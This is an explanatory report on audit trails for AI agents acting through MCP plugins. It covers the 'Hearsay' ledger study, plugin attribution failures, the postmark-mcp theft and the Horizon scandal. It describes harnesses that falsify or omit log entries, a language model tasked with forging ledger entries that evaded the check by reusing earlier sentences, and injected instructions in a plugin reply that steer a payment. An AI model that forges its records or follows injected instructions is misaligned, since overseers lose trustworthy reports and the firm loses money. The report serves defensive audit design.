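In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues' remedy is to put one recorder where the harness calls the model and another where it acts on its surroundings, because no harness can avoid doing either.

1. A proxy between the harness and the model copies every request and every reply.
2. A monitor on the computer logs each program that starts and each file that changes. In later tests it also logged each program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded.
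3. Both recorders write to a ledger outside the harness's control. The ledger is append-only, and a public service time-stamps its latest hash.
4. After the run, a program divides the harness's record into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or the output of one tool.
5. The program compares the two accounts in both directions. A unit that is in the ledger but missing from the record is an omission. A unit that is in the record but missing from the ledger is a fabrication or a rewrite.

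The program has to compare the record and the ledger in both directions, because each direction misses discrepancies that the other finds. If it only looked up the record's entries in the ledger, a harness could hide a payment by leaving it out of the record.

A harness also records some things that never pass through the proxy, such as the output of the final tool call, which it doesn't send back to the model. The program needs a short list of exemptions for these, or it will flag genuine records. The exemptions depend on a unit's position in the record, not its content, because a forger could copy exempt wording.

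| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged as containing something false |
|---|---|---|
| 115 pairs from runs with a DeepSeek model, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 with all exemptions, 37 with those fixed beforehand |
| 84 runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| 56 later runs with GPT-5.5, two other harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

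In the earliest of these tests, the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading the records, so the count of one false alarm is biased low. For the 84 runs, they finalized every rule before the first run. The comparison in the other direction reported omissions in 15 of those 84 records, all of them real, because SWE-agent had dropped the calls.

The last row also needs a qualification because the original scoring script couldn't properly read exported copies of one harness's record, which is stored as a database. With that script, the program found only three of the eight omissions in those copies. It found all eight once the researchers decoded the export.

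Zero false alarms in 84 records is a strong result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, at the 95% confidence level. A firm whose agents complete 1,000 runs a day could face up to about 35 false alarms a day. To check that the rules weren't too lax to flag anything, the researchers compared 199 clean records with ledgers from unrelated runs, and the program flagged all 199.

The ledger takes few resources to run. The proxy added about a millisecond to each call, and the ledger took up a little under three times the space of the records it checked. Giving the ledger to the model readers hardly changed how often they named the fault. The researchers didn't ask them to use it to look for alterations, which a program found by comparing the ledger with the records.

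### Attacks on the ledger

Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the contents of the ledger, and asked it to slip one false entry into each of 100 records. It wrote new text in 65 attempts, and the program caught all of them. In the other 35, it reused a sentence that the model had written elsewhere in the run, and the program missed all of them because it only checked that the sentence was somewhere in the ledger.

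The researchers also tried a stricter check, in which each ledger entry can support only one entry in the record. It still passed 12 of the 16 reused sentences in the first 50 attempts, because it exempted repeated messages. They then narrowed the exemption to tool outputs, which a harness may legitimately store twice. The attacker knew about this change in the second 50 attempts, and the check still caught every one. But it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

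A harness that had never paid a supplier could copy the reply from a payment to another supplier. A payment log would be especially open to this, because many genuine replies are just the word "executed". The firm could prevent this by giving each call its own reference number and requiring the reply to repeat it.

Tampering is harder to detect when the harness gives the false result to the model as well as the record. In 14 runs, the researchers used a modified harness that changed a failed software test to a passed one before the result reached either. The false result then entered the ledger through the proxy, so the ledger's copy of the conversation matched the record. The exit code did not match, because the monitor had taken it directly from the test program. A test failed in 11 of the 14 runs, and the exit codes revealed the change in all 11. They raised no alarm in 14 runs without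 tampering.

All of this assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. If Ana's firm controlled both the harness and the ledger, it could rewrite both. The model provider's log, where there is one, could serve as an outside check. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. In the later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about 73% of the calls, though these matched too. A firm that wants this evidence should probably collect it soon after the run and not count on getting all of it. The copies would show the instructions the model sent to the harness, but not whether the harness carried them out.

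### What the ledger misses when a plugin acts

The study covered five harnesses, one operator and coding tasks that took at most seven minutes. In the 84 runs with rules fixed beforehand, the only way out of each agent's sandbox was the proxy to the model, so no agent could have called a remote plugin. The results are good evidence that a second record can expose a false harness log, but they don't measure how well the method works for an agent that pays invoices through other companies.

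The answer depends partly on where the recorders are. The exit codes exposed the harness's false reports because the test program ran on a computer the researchers were monitoring. Ana's firm can't put a recorder on the plugin owner's computers. The most it can do is send every outside call through a gateway at the edge of its own network, which logs the call and forwards it. The gateway's log would have the same gap as the harness log. It would contain the request to pay invoice 7731 and the reply "executed", but nothing the plugin did in between.

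If the plugin replied "executed" without paying anyone, the harness log and the gateway log would match because both would contain the false reply. The firm would be like an auditor with two authentic copies of a letter from Citadelle. It needs a record taken directly from the system that moves the money, as the counterpart of the exit code.

### PeerReview and a log for every party

In 2007, Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel published a more general method, PeerReview, for networks in which different organisations run the computers and none fully trusts the others. Every computer keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. The sender of each message includes a signed hash of its log up to that point, and the receiver returns a signed acknowledgement. If the sender later produces a log without the message, the receiver can use the signed hash to prove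 that the sender has changed its log.

Other computers in the network act as witnesses. They collect the signed hashes and check whether any computer has shown different histories to different partners. They also request a computer's log and replay it by running a clean copy of its software on the recorded inputs and comparing the results with the recorded outputs. A mismatch is evidence that any third party can check. A computer stays under suspicion if it doesn't provide its log, but an honest one can always clear itself by providing it.

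For invoice 7731, the firm, the plugin and the payment service would each keep such a log. The plugin's owner could no longer deny having received the request, and the firm couldn't later change the amount it had asked for. The plugin's messages to the payment service, which the firm's gateway misses, would be in the signed logs of both the plugin and the payment service.

Replay would be the difficult part. It only works for software that always gives the same output for the same input, and language models often don't. A witness could avoid this problem by treating the model's replies as incoming messages and replaying only the harness. The plugin's owner would also have to let a witness run the plugin's code, which a commercial company might well refuse. And replay wouldn't reveal an error caused by an outdated supplier list if the plugin had followed the list correctly, although the log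 might show which entry it had used.

A firm can keep a ledger like the one in *Hearsay* on its own, but PeerReview depends on every party taking part, so the plugin's owner and the payment service would have to adopt it too. Signed receipts from the plugin would be a smaller step in that direction.

### Reconciling one morning's log

Suppose Ana's firm has installed a gateway, and someone other than the harness's administrator runs it. At noon a program compares the two logs for the morning. These are the lines that matter:

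| Line | Harness log | Gateway log | Type of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11, call: pay invoice 7731, 4,800 euros | The same | None |
| 2 | 10:02:15, reply: "executed" | 10:02:15, reply: "executed", payment reference P-5518 | Shortened entry |
| 3 | 10:02:16, approval check: no second signature | Nothing | Internal event |
| 4 | Nothing | 10:20:40, call: pay invoice 7740, 950 euros | Omission |
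| 5 | 10:31:07, call: pay invoice 7752, 480 euros | 10:31:07, call: pay invoice 7752, 4,800 euros | Rewrite |
| 6 | 11:15:30, reply: "supplier's bank details verified" | Nothing | Fabrication or bypass |
| 7 | 11:59:59, call: pay invoice 7760, 120 euros | Nothing before noon | Timing |

The timing difference on line 7 is like the uncashed cheque. The gateway forwarded the call at 12:00:01, so its entry is in the afternoon's log, and the difference should disappear at the next comparison. If a difference like this one remains, the harness may never have sent the call, or the call may have bypassed the gateway.

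Line 3 needs an exemption because the harness checked for the signature internally and sent nothing through the gateway. The exemption should cover only entries for internal checks like this one, and the firm should compare approvals with a different record, such as the one in its approval system. Here the entry counts against the firm, which requires a second signature on payments above 1,000 euros and paid without one.

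Shortening the reply on line 2 removed the payment reference, so the firm should change the harness to save the whole reply.

Line 4 is the most urgent, since 950 euros may have left the firm without an entry in the log that people normally read. The harness may have crashed before it saved the entry, or somebody may have removed it. We can't tell from the two logs which happened, but we might from an earlier copy of the harness log.

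The logs disagree about the amount on line 5. The second record, the gateway's log, could be the wrong one, because the gateway's operator could have changed the amount. The payment service's record of the amount it sent would show which log to doubt.

Line 6 has two explanations that call for different responses. The harness may have recorded a reply that never came, or the agent may have reached an outside service by a route that avoids the gateway. The missing gateway entry rules out the second explanation only if the firm's network blocks every other route, as the sandbox did in *Hearsay*.

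The comparison does not flag line 1, even though that is the payment that went wrong. The harness and gateway records match on the invoice and the amount, and neither contains an account number. When the firm asks the payment service about reference P-5518, it learns that the money went to an account ending in 3306, which appears nowhere in the firm's own records.

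## How attribution fails when a plugin acts

Ana's firm now knows that the money for invoice 7731 went to an account ending in 3306, and wants to know who chose that account. The plugin made the payment request, so the answer depends on how the plugin works. Plugins can break the trail in seven ways. Each leaves at least one of the four attribution questions (credential, software, authority and cause) unanswered.

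### One service account for every customer

Suppose the plugin's owner has a single account with the payment service and pays all its customers' invoices through it. The harness log contains Ana's request, the call and the reply "executed". The payment service's log contains the plugin owner's account, the sum and the destination. If the plugin serves 300 firms, the payment log shows whose credential was used, but not which firm the payment was for or who authorised it. Ana's firm might struggle even to prove that the payment was its own.

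Many plugins are built this way. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, point out that outside services approve a plugin's requests on the plugin's identity alone and can't see which agent is behind them. They analysed the source code of 6,137 MCP servers and ran some of those whose code left doubt. They found that 2,846 servers (46.4%) either lacked authorisation or reused an earlier authorisation without tying it to the caller. They classed another 2,554 as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group, so the share among classified servers is nearer 53%. Both figures probably overstate the problem for audit trails, because some of these plugins run on one person's computer and have only one caller.

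The plugin's owner can fix this by opening a separate sub-account for each customer or by using delegated tokens. Adding a customer code to each payment request would be cheaper, but the payment service couldn't check that the plugin had sent the right code. Ana's firm can't make any of these changes itself, but if the plugin allows it, the firm can open its own account with the payment service and have the plugin pay only from that account.

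### Forwarding the user's token

A plugin may instead call the payment service with the same token it received from the harness. The payment log then contains Ana's name but no sign of the plugin. An investigator with only that log would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the purchasing agent had called the payment service directly. The harness log would reveal the mistake, since it contains a call to the plugin and none to the payment service.

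Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the July 2026 version of the standard, requires a plugin to accept only tokens issued for its own use and forbids it from passing them on. To call another service that requires a token, the plugin needs a separate one from that service's authorization server.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids a plugin from accepting an access token that wasn't issued for it and forwarding that token to an outside service, partly because this damages audit trails. The outside service's log may attribute the plugin's requests to the wrong source. The plugin may also be unable to tell its own callers apart, because it can't necessarily read a token that another company issued.

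Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, looked for token forwarding in the source code of 14,353 servers from MCP's public registry. His scanner flagged 98 of them. He checked 42 of its findings by hand and judged 33 correct, which gives a corrected rate of about 0.54% of servers. He also checked 120 files that the scanner had not flagged and found that two forwarded tokens, so the true rate could be much higher.

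One public example is a GitLab bug report, *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*. It describes how rmcp-openapi-server, a program that connects agents to existing web services, forwards the client's token straight to the service behind it.

Ana's firm can partly defend against this by issuing tokens that are valid only at the plugin, since MCP clients must name the intended service when they request a token. A payment service that checks which service a token was issued for will reject a forwarded one.

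The plugin's owner must then find another way to act for Ana. According to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a personal blog post, MCP leaves this to each developer, and companies are improvising while a request for built-in token exchange stays open. The easiest substitute is one service account for all customers. If a plugin stops forwarding tokens, the payment log may therefore show the plugin's name instead of Ana's.

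### The confused deputy

A plugin with many customers usually has wider permissions than any one of them. If it doesn't check what each caller is allowed to do, one customer's agent can get it to pay from another customer's balance. Suppose another customer's agent asks the plugin to pay invoice 7731 from the firm's balance, and the plugin does. The firm's harness log has no entry, and the payment log has an ordinary request from a trusted plugin. Nobody entitled to authorise the payment did so, and only the plugin's log might identify the caller.

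MCP's guidance deals with a narrower case involving consent. Some plugins connect many client programs to an outside service under one fixed client ID. When Ana first approves access, the outside service may store her approval in her browser. An attacker who registers another program with the plugin may be able to use that stored approval without Ana seeing a consent page for the new program. The outside service's log records that Ana consented to the plugin, but she gave that consent for a different program.

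To prevent this, the plugin must keep a list of the programs each user has approved and ask the user before connecting a new one. The consent page must name the program, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the access. An investigator could also use the list to check whether Ana had approved the program that made a request.

The July 2026 version deprecates the automatic registration that the attack relies on, but plugins can still support it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found some kind of registration flaw in 96.6% of the 119 servers tested. All of them offered automatic registration, so the figure doesn't apply to plugins in general.

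To keep audit trails clear, the guidance recommends that plugins start with minimal permissions, request more when an operation needs them, and log each increase with an identifier that links it to other records. Ana's firm can limit what it grants the plugin in the same way. If the firm lets the plugin pay only known suppliers from its balance, a stranger's agent can't use the plugin to send that money to a new account.

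### Services behind the plugin

The plugin may have got the account number from a supplier directory that a fourth company runs. The harness log contains the call to the plugin and the reply, and the payment log contains the account ending in 3306. The directory appears in neither log, so the firm can't determine the cause from them and doesn't know that there is another company to ask.

Such chains are common. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 connected onward to an outside platform or another remote service on the user's behalf.

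The source of a plugin's output can be hard to trace. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, found 5,163 distinct ads in the replies of 226 MCP servers and looked for signs of who had inserted each one. They attributed 54.4% to the server's owner and 4.0% to another service or third-party content, but couldn't tell who had inserted the remaining 41.7%. They warn that owners leave the clearest traces, so the count may miss other companies' ads.

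One proposal is for plugins to label each ad with the advertiser's name and the reason the ad was selected. If its owner cooperated, a plugin could do the same for bank details by returning the account number with the name of the directory and the time of the lookup. The firm could avoid the lookup by sending the account number from its own supplier list, if the plugin accepts one, and asking the payment service to refuse any other.

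### Changes after approval

Suppose the firm's staff tested and approved the plugin in June. Its owner can change the code the next day, and neither the harness log nor the payment log will show the change. The owner can also change the tool's description, which the model reads when deciding what to call. Both logs may name the right plugin, but nobody can tell from them whether the approved version made the payment.

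Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the registry and found that 40.6% had changed silently at least once, meaning that a description or destination changed while the server's identifiers stayed the same. Many of these changes are probably harmless, since reworded descriptions were the most common kind. But 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan is concerned that neither the registry nor an existing user can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, though he doesn't claim that any of these moves was malicious. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so nobody can use it to look up a tool's past description.

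The firm can deal with changed descriptions on its own. The harness stores a hash of the tool list at approval, compares it with the hash of each later list, and stops if they differ. Since July 2026, plugins have had to state how long a client may reuse a saved copy of the list, so the log should contain the version the model actually read. If a plugin runs on the firm's computers, the firm can also pin the version it installs and check the package's hash.

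Plugin code that runs on its owner's servers is harder to check. The Model Context Protocol now recommends that servers identify themselves in every reply. The harness can log that information, but the plugin's owner supplies it. In *ProbeID* (2026), researchers sent the same test requests to tools on 16 servers for up to 77 days. The responses of seven tools drifted although every recorded server version stayed the same, so an unchanged version number doesn't prove that a tool behaves as before. Drift doesn't prove that the code has changed either, since one of the seven tools reported current conditions and its answers would change anyway.

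They also ran such tests before use, in an experiment that replaced tools after approval. The replacements corrupted 93 of 1,476 calls without the tests and 20 of 1,159 with them. Testing a payment tool this way is awkward because each test could move money. Ana's firm could still test the plugin's supplier lookup, if the plugin offers that as a separate tool.

### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 a developer called "phanpak" used a change of this kind to steal emails. Postmark, a service that sends email for other businesses, publishes an official MCP server so that AI assistants can use it. Phanpak copied the server's code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers considered the copy the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

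According to Koi Security, which discovered the problem, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent the developer a blind copy of every email.

In a firm that used the package, the harness log would typically contain the agent's call, with the intended recipient and text, and then a message that the email had been sent. The package added the extra recipient after that call, when it prepared the request to Postmark, so the mail service's log was the best place to find the copy. Even there, the firm appeared to have added the recipient itself, because the request used the firm's own credential. In *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), Snyk told users to search their email logs for blind copies to the developer's domain.

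Koi's risk software, not a log, flagged the package for suspicious behaviour, according to Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails*, and the developer deleted it from npm after Koi made contact. Copies already installed kept working. In ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, Koi's co-founder says that such plugins don't appear in companies' software inventories and bypass their supplier reviews. This seems plausible, because an employee can install one without involving anyone else.

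The scale of the theft is uncertain. Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) reports more than 1,500 downloads a week, while Paubox, an email security company, reports 1,643 in total. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the package was clean for only two days, which is consistent with a total only slightly above the weekly figure. Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 exposed emails is based on download counts and may well be too high, since automated systems also download packages and never send an email with them.

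A daily comparison of the recipients in the harness log with those in the mail service's log would have exposed the extra address on the first day. Locking the package version would have protected a firm that already had 1.0.15, but a firm that first installed the package on 18 September would have locked in the malicious version. To avoid that, it would have needed to notice that Postmark wasn't the publisher.

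### Instructions in a plugin's reply

A plugin can also mislead an agent without any change to the plugin's code, through prompt injection like that in the altered invoice. Suppose the plugin's reply about invoice 7731 includes an outsider's note that the supplier has a new bank account, and the agent then asks the plugin to pay that account. The payment log again contains a valid request and no trace of the outsider.

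The reply passed through the firm's harness, so the firm may already have the most important evidence. If the harness saved the whole reply, searching for the account number will lead to the plugin. The log still wouldn't show who wrote the note, since the plugin may have copied it from the supplier's file, an email or another service.

Surapani and colleagues propose that the system check both the agent's authority and whether the content that prompted a call is allowed to trigger it. Ana's firm could do a simple version of this without the plugin owner's help, by stopping any payment whose account number first appeared in a tool's reply and asking a person to confirm the number with the supplier.

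Advertising is a milder form of the same problem. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which sponsored tags, list positions and promotional wording changed which products agents chose. Of the 6,499 ads they checked for disclosure, only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label. If a purchasing agent picks a paper supplier because a plugin's owner earns a commission, the harness log will show the offer and the choice but may well omit the commission. Ads are still rare, though, and only 0.57% of the open servers in their census showed evidence of any.

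Hidden instructions in tool descriptions also seem to be rare. Kraishan's scanner found none in 14,353 servers. It searched for recognisable wording, so it could have missed disguised instructions, and it didn't examine what the tools return when an agent calls them.

### Payments after the session ends

Ana closes the conversation at 10:05, but the plugin may still have a working credential. At midnight it retries a payment it has wrongly marked as failed, and another 4,800 euros leaves the firm. The harness log has no entries after 10:05, and the payment log shows a valid credential and a normal request. It isn't clear who authorised the second payment, or whether any instruction caused it.

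Some payments made after the user has gone are legitimate. If Ana had asked for the invoice to be paid on its due date, the plugin would have had to act after she had gone. The payment log would look the same whether or not she had asked for this, unless the plugin attached a reference to her original request.

MCP doesn't signal to a plugin that a conversation is over. The July 2026 version removed sessions from the protocol, so each request is independent, and closing a chat window doesn't cancel a credential. Access tokens may expire within minutes, but a plugin can also hold a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without prompting the user. A static API key, a fixed string that works like a password, usually lasts until somebody cancels it.

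*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports that the security company Astrix analysed more than 5,200 open-source servers and found that 53% relied on long-lived static secrets and 8.5% used OAuth. Huang and colleagues describe servers for Slack and Amazon's cloud that sign in once with powerful credentials and use them for every later call, whoever makes it.

MCP's rules recommend short-lived access tokens. For programs that can't keep a secret, such as apps on a user's computer, the authorization server must also replace the refresh token each time the program uses it. This can reveal theft, because either the thief or the real program will eventually present a token that has already been replaced. Replacing tokens doesn't stop a plugin from using its own valid token late.

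If the firm issued the credential the plugin pays with, it can set the credential to expire early or cancel it when the task ends. It can also compare the payment service's list of payments with its own gateway log each day and query any payment that has no matching call. If the plugin pays through its owner's account, the firm has no credential to cancel and has to ask the owner or the payment service to stop the payments.

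### How many plugins check who is calling

Authorisation is optional in MCP. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends its OAuth rules for plugins reached over the web, while plugins on the user's own computer should take their credentials from that computer's settings.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 internet-facing servers in July 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed companies about their own agents. 43% used shared or generic service accounts for them and 31% let them act under a person's identity, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*. Companies could give more than one answer.

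| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | Searched internet-scanning databases, then contacted each server | 40.55% had no authentication, 29% used static keys or tokens, 30.45% used OAuth |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | 332,130 remote addresses | Tried to connect without credentials | 30.5% let them in, 48.1% were behind credentials |
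| Padilla | 414 remote servers | Ran active security tests | 91.8% had no OAuth |
| Huang and colleagues | 6,137 servers' source code | Analysed the code and ran some servers | 46.4% didn't properly tie authorisation to the caller |
| Skverer | Over 5,200 open-source servers | Analysed how they handle credentials | 53% relied on long-lived static secrets |
| Help Net Security | 228 IT and security professionals | Online survey | 43% used shared or generic accounts for agents |

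The two largest surveys of live servers agree fairly well. In the November census, 39% of addresses were open, excluding the roughly 71,000 that neither opened nor requested credentials. Zhou and colleagues found 41%. Padilla's figure is higher, perhaps because open servers are easier to test.

When Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of open servers, most were tests or demonstrations, so an open server isn't necessarily one that a firm would trust with its invoices. But one was a company's internal customer database, with more than 5,000 records that anyone could read.

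Authentication also doesn't always identify a person. If a static key belongs to a whole firm, the plugin's log can't contain Ana's name unless the harness sends it separately. OAuth gives individual users a standard way to sign in, but only about three in ten servers in Zhou and colleagues' sample used it.

The company survey is weaker evidence because Aembit, which sells identity products for software, funded it and helped write the questions, according to SecurityBrief UK. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organizations couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, done with the identity company Strata, 28% of respondents could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system across all their environments.

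Much less is known about how many plugins keep logs. A researcher who contacts a server from outside can't see its log, and Kraishan's scanner doesn't include missing logs among the eight weaknesses it looks for. MCP's Logging feature lets a plugin send diagnostic messages to the client, but the July 2026 version deprecates it and points developers to general tracing tools. The same version specifies how to carry trace identifiers in MCP requests, which gives plugin owners a standard way to link their logs to the firm's if they keep logs.

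The log may also disappear with the plugin. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round of tests, 41.6% were gone about three days later. Many were probably short-lived experiments, but an investigator who starts a week after a payment can't assume the plugin still exists.

Researchers have also searched for malicious "skills", which are bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to perform a task. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, or about one in 630. One actor was responsible for 54.1% of the activity. The platforms removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) identified 83 malicious skills, some of which stole credentials that a thief could use to act in the owner's name.

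### The seven failures for invoice 7731

The table sorts the failures by how much Ana's firm can do about them alone. It applies if the firm has a gateway and can obtain its own payment records, and if the plugin runs on its owner's servers.

| Failure | How it could look for invoice 7731 | Question left open | Can the firm repair it alone? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a reply steers the agent | A reply contains the account ending in 3306, and the agent then asks to pay it | Whose instruction caused it | Mostly | Save full replies and confirm new accounts with the supplier |
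| The plugin acts after the session | A second payment of 4,800 euros has no matching call | Who authorised it and whose instruction caused it | Yes, if the firm issued the credential | Cancel the credential after the task and compare records daily |
| The code or description changes | The harness log names the approved plugin, but its code is new | Which software made the call | Only for the description | The firm hashes the description, and the owner announces and records code changes |
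| The plugin forwards Ana's token | The payment log contains Ana's name but not the plugin's | Which software made the call | No, though it can restrict where the token works | The owner obtains a separate token for the payment service |
| One account serves all customers | The payment log contains the plugin's account but not the firm's name | Who authorised it | No | The owner opens sub-accounts or uses delegated tokens |
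| Another customer misuses the plugin's permissions | The payment log has a payment from the firm's balance, and the harness log has no call | Who authorised it and whose instruction caused it | No, though it can limit what it grants the plugin | The owner checks each caller's rights on every call |
| The plugin calls a hidden service | The account number came from a directory that neither log mentions | Whose instruction caused it | No, unless it can supply the account number itself | The owner returns the source of the number with its reply |

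## When another company holds the log

The plugin owner's log would probably show why the money for invoice 7731 went to the account ending in 3306. Ana's firm can ask for the log, but the request may fail for any of five reasons.

| Problem | Possible reply from the plugin's owner | What the firm can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody kept a log | "We don't record supplier lookups." | Look for traces in other companies' records |
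| The log has expired | "We delete logs after 30 days." | Ask at once about backups |
| The firm can't obtain it | "We don't share logs with customers." | Use a contractual right or go to court |
| It lacks the fields the firm needs | A line with a time, a sum and "success" | Search other records for the missing detail |
| Its writer has an interest in the outcome | "Your agent sent us that account number." | Compare it with a record the owner didn't write |

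A court order to hand over a log is useless if the plugin's owner never kept one. Most plugin owners have no duty to keep logs, whereas brokers must report to the Consolidated Audit Trail. Even a company willing to cooperate may return only part of the record, as the model provider did in the later *Hearsay* runs.

### Horizon and the sub-postmasters

All five problems arose at Britain's Post Office, where sub-postmasters run many branches under contract and are liable for certain losses. From 1999 the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in its branches, which Fujitsu supplied and operated. At the end of each accounting period, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold, and the sub-postmaster counted what was there. If the count fell short, the Post Office generally expected the sub-postmaster to pay the difference.

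Some of the shortfalls existed only in the accounts. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could produce false losses. Yet the Post Office claimed for years that the data was always accurate. Between 2000 and 2013 it used Horizon data to prosecute people in England and Wales, arguing that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain the losses. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland also relied on the data. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation.

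About 555 claimants took the Post Office to court. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court ruling on the Horizon system, describes how Fujitsu kept the fullest record, an audit store that included the keys people had pressed in each branch. The Post Office had to ask Fujitsu for extracts, and Fujitsu charged for requests beyond a yearly limit. The parties disagreed about the price, but the figures they discussed were hundreds of pounds per request. Some Post Office documents suggest that the charges discouraged staff from asking.

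The Post Office therefore relied mostly on management data, which was easier to access but less complete. In October 2012 a customer at the Lepton branch paid a phone bill of £76.09. The management data showed that the sub-postmaster had reversed the payment, and the Post Office made him pay that amount. He denied reversing it and brought in a forensic accountant. When a Fujitsu engineer checked the audit data, it showed that the sub-postmaster had not reversed the payment.

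Fraser accepted that the Post Office couldn't consult the audit store for every routine correction, since it issued more than 100,000 a year. But he saw no good reason for it not to consult the store in a serious dispute, and he didn't accept Fujitsu's fees as an excuse.

Sub-postmasters had much less information. They could see their own transactions for 42 days, later 60, and could print them on till rolls. Horizon had no way to record that a sub-postmaster disputed a figure. To open for the next accounting period, they had to pay any shortfall or, if it was more than £150, ask for time to pay. They could phone a helpline to object, but the accounts would still show that they had accepted the figure.

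### Who could change a branch's accounts

Fujitsu's support staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. An inserted transaction could look as if the sub-postmaster had made it. This became clear only after Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, gave evidence and other Fujitsu witnesses accepted that he was right. According to Fraser, Fujitsu had tried to keep the extent of these powers from the court until shortly before the trial, and it may not have fully disclosed them even to the Post Office.

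Fujitsu kept no logs of this powerful access before 2009. From then until July 2015, the logs recorded when a user logged on and off, but not what the user did in between. The claimants' expert found that staff had used one of the most powerful roles 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once every working day. Nobody could establish from the logs what they had changed each time, which makes this a severe case of the missing-field problem.

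Fujitsu also wrote the records of its fault investigations. In 2001 several branches complained of "phantom transactions" that nobody had entered. Engineers from Royal Mail visited one branch and saw them happen. At another branch, a Fujitsu investigator noted activity that corresponded to presses on the screen, with no sign that anyone was there. Fujitsu still closed the case as "No fault in product" and attributed the transactions to user error, so an investigator who searched only the closing codes would have found nothing wrong with Horizon. Fraser rejected both of Fujitsu's conclusions as self-serving.

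### What remained in Fujitsu's archive

Fujitsu's contract required an audit trail that nobody could alter or delete, but Fujitsu deleted audit data once its retention period ended. *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2023) states that this period was 18 months until January 2004 and seven years after that. Fujitsu stopped deleting the data in 2014, so its archive now starts in about June 2007.

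That was too late for Lee Castleton, who ran the Marine Drive branch in 2004. The Post Office sued him over a shortfall and won in 2007, and the costs bankrupted him. When the inquiry asked for the original data behind a spreadsheet from his case, Fujitsu no longer had it. A search of other files turned up a CD with three weeks of the branch's records, but not those for the day shown on the spreadsheet.

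In 2001 Fujitsu discovered that six days of the trail for August 2000 were missing because tapes at both of its data centres had failed. It sent one tape away for examination, but the courier lost it. Specialists expected to recover only 85% of the other. Fujitsu reportedly found enough data elsewhere to reduce the gap to one day. Keeping two copies gave less protection than it seemed to, because the same kind of tape failed in both places.

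The extracts also had no field for software faults. They generally listed the user, counter, time, product, quantity and value. Patterson said Fujitsu could not confirm that this data alone was enough for a postmaster to tell whether Horizon was working correctly.

Patterson's statement also makes the audit store look less reliable than the 2019 judgment suggests. Fraser called it a complete and accurate record, though he also mentioned gaps and duplicates. Patterson describes several incidents that may have affected the store or its extracts, including omissions by Fujitsu's operators and duplicate transactions. Fujitsu has identified about 2,400 requests for extracts since November 2002 but says it could not forensically check the reliability of each extract. The audit data was probably still the best evidence available, and the Lepton case shows how much better it could be than the alternative,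 but somebody needed to test its reliability.

The inquiry has not yet published its full account of who knew what. Williams (2026) said in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the remaining five volumes were some months from completion.

Ana's firm is in roughly the Post Office's position, since it has a contract with the company that holds the log and can pay for an extract. Ana is more like a sub-postmaster. Her firm could blame her for the payment based on the plugin's log, but she has no contract with the plugin's owner and no right of her own to ask for the underlying data, except perhaps her personal data. A firm that might discipline an employee over an agent's action should therefore agree in advance to obtain the full log and show it to the employee.

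### Synapse's missing ledger

Synapse was an American company that connected consumer finance apps to banks. The banks held many customers' money in pooled accounts, and Synapse's ledger recorded how much belonged to each person. Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, and in the following weeks more than 100,000 people lost access to their money. The court-appointed trustee, Jelena McWilliams, reported that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers were owed according to the ledger.

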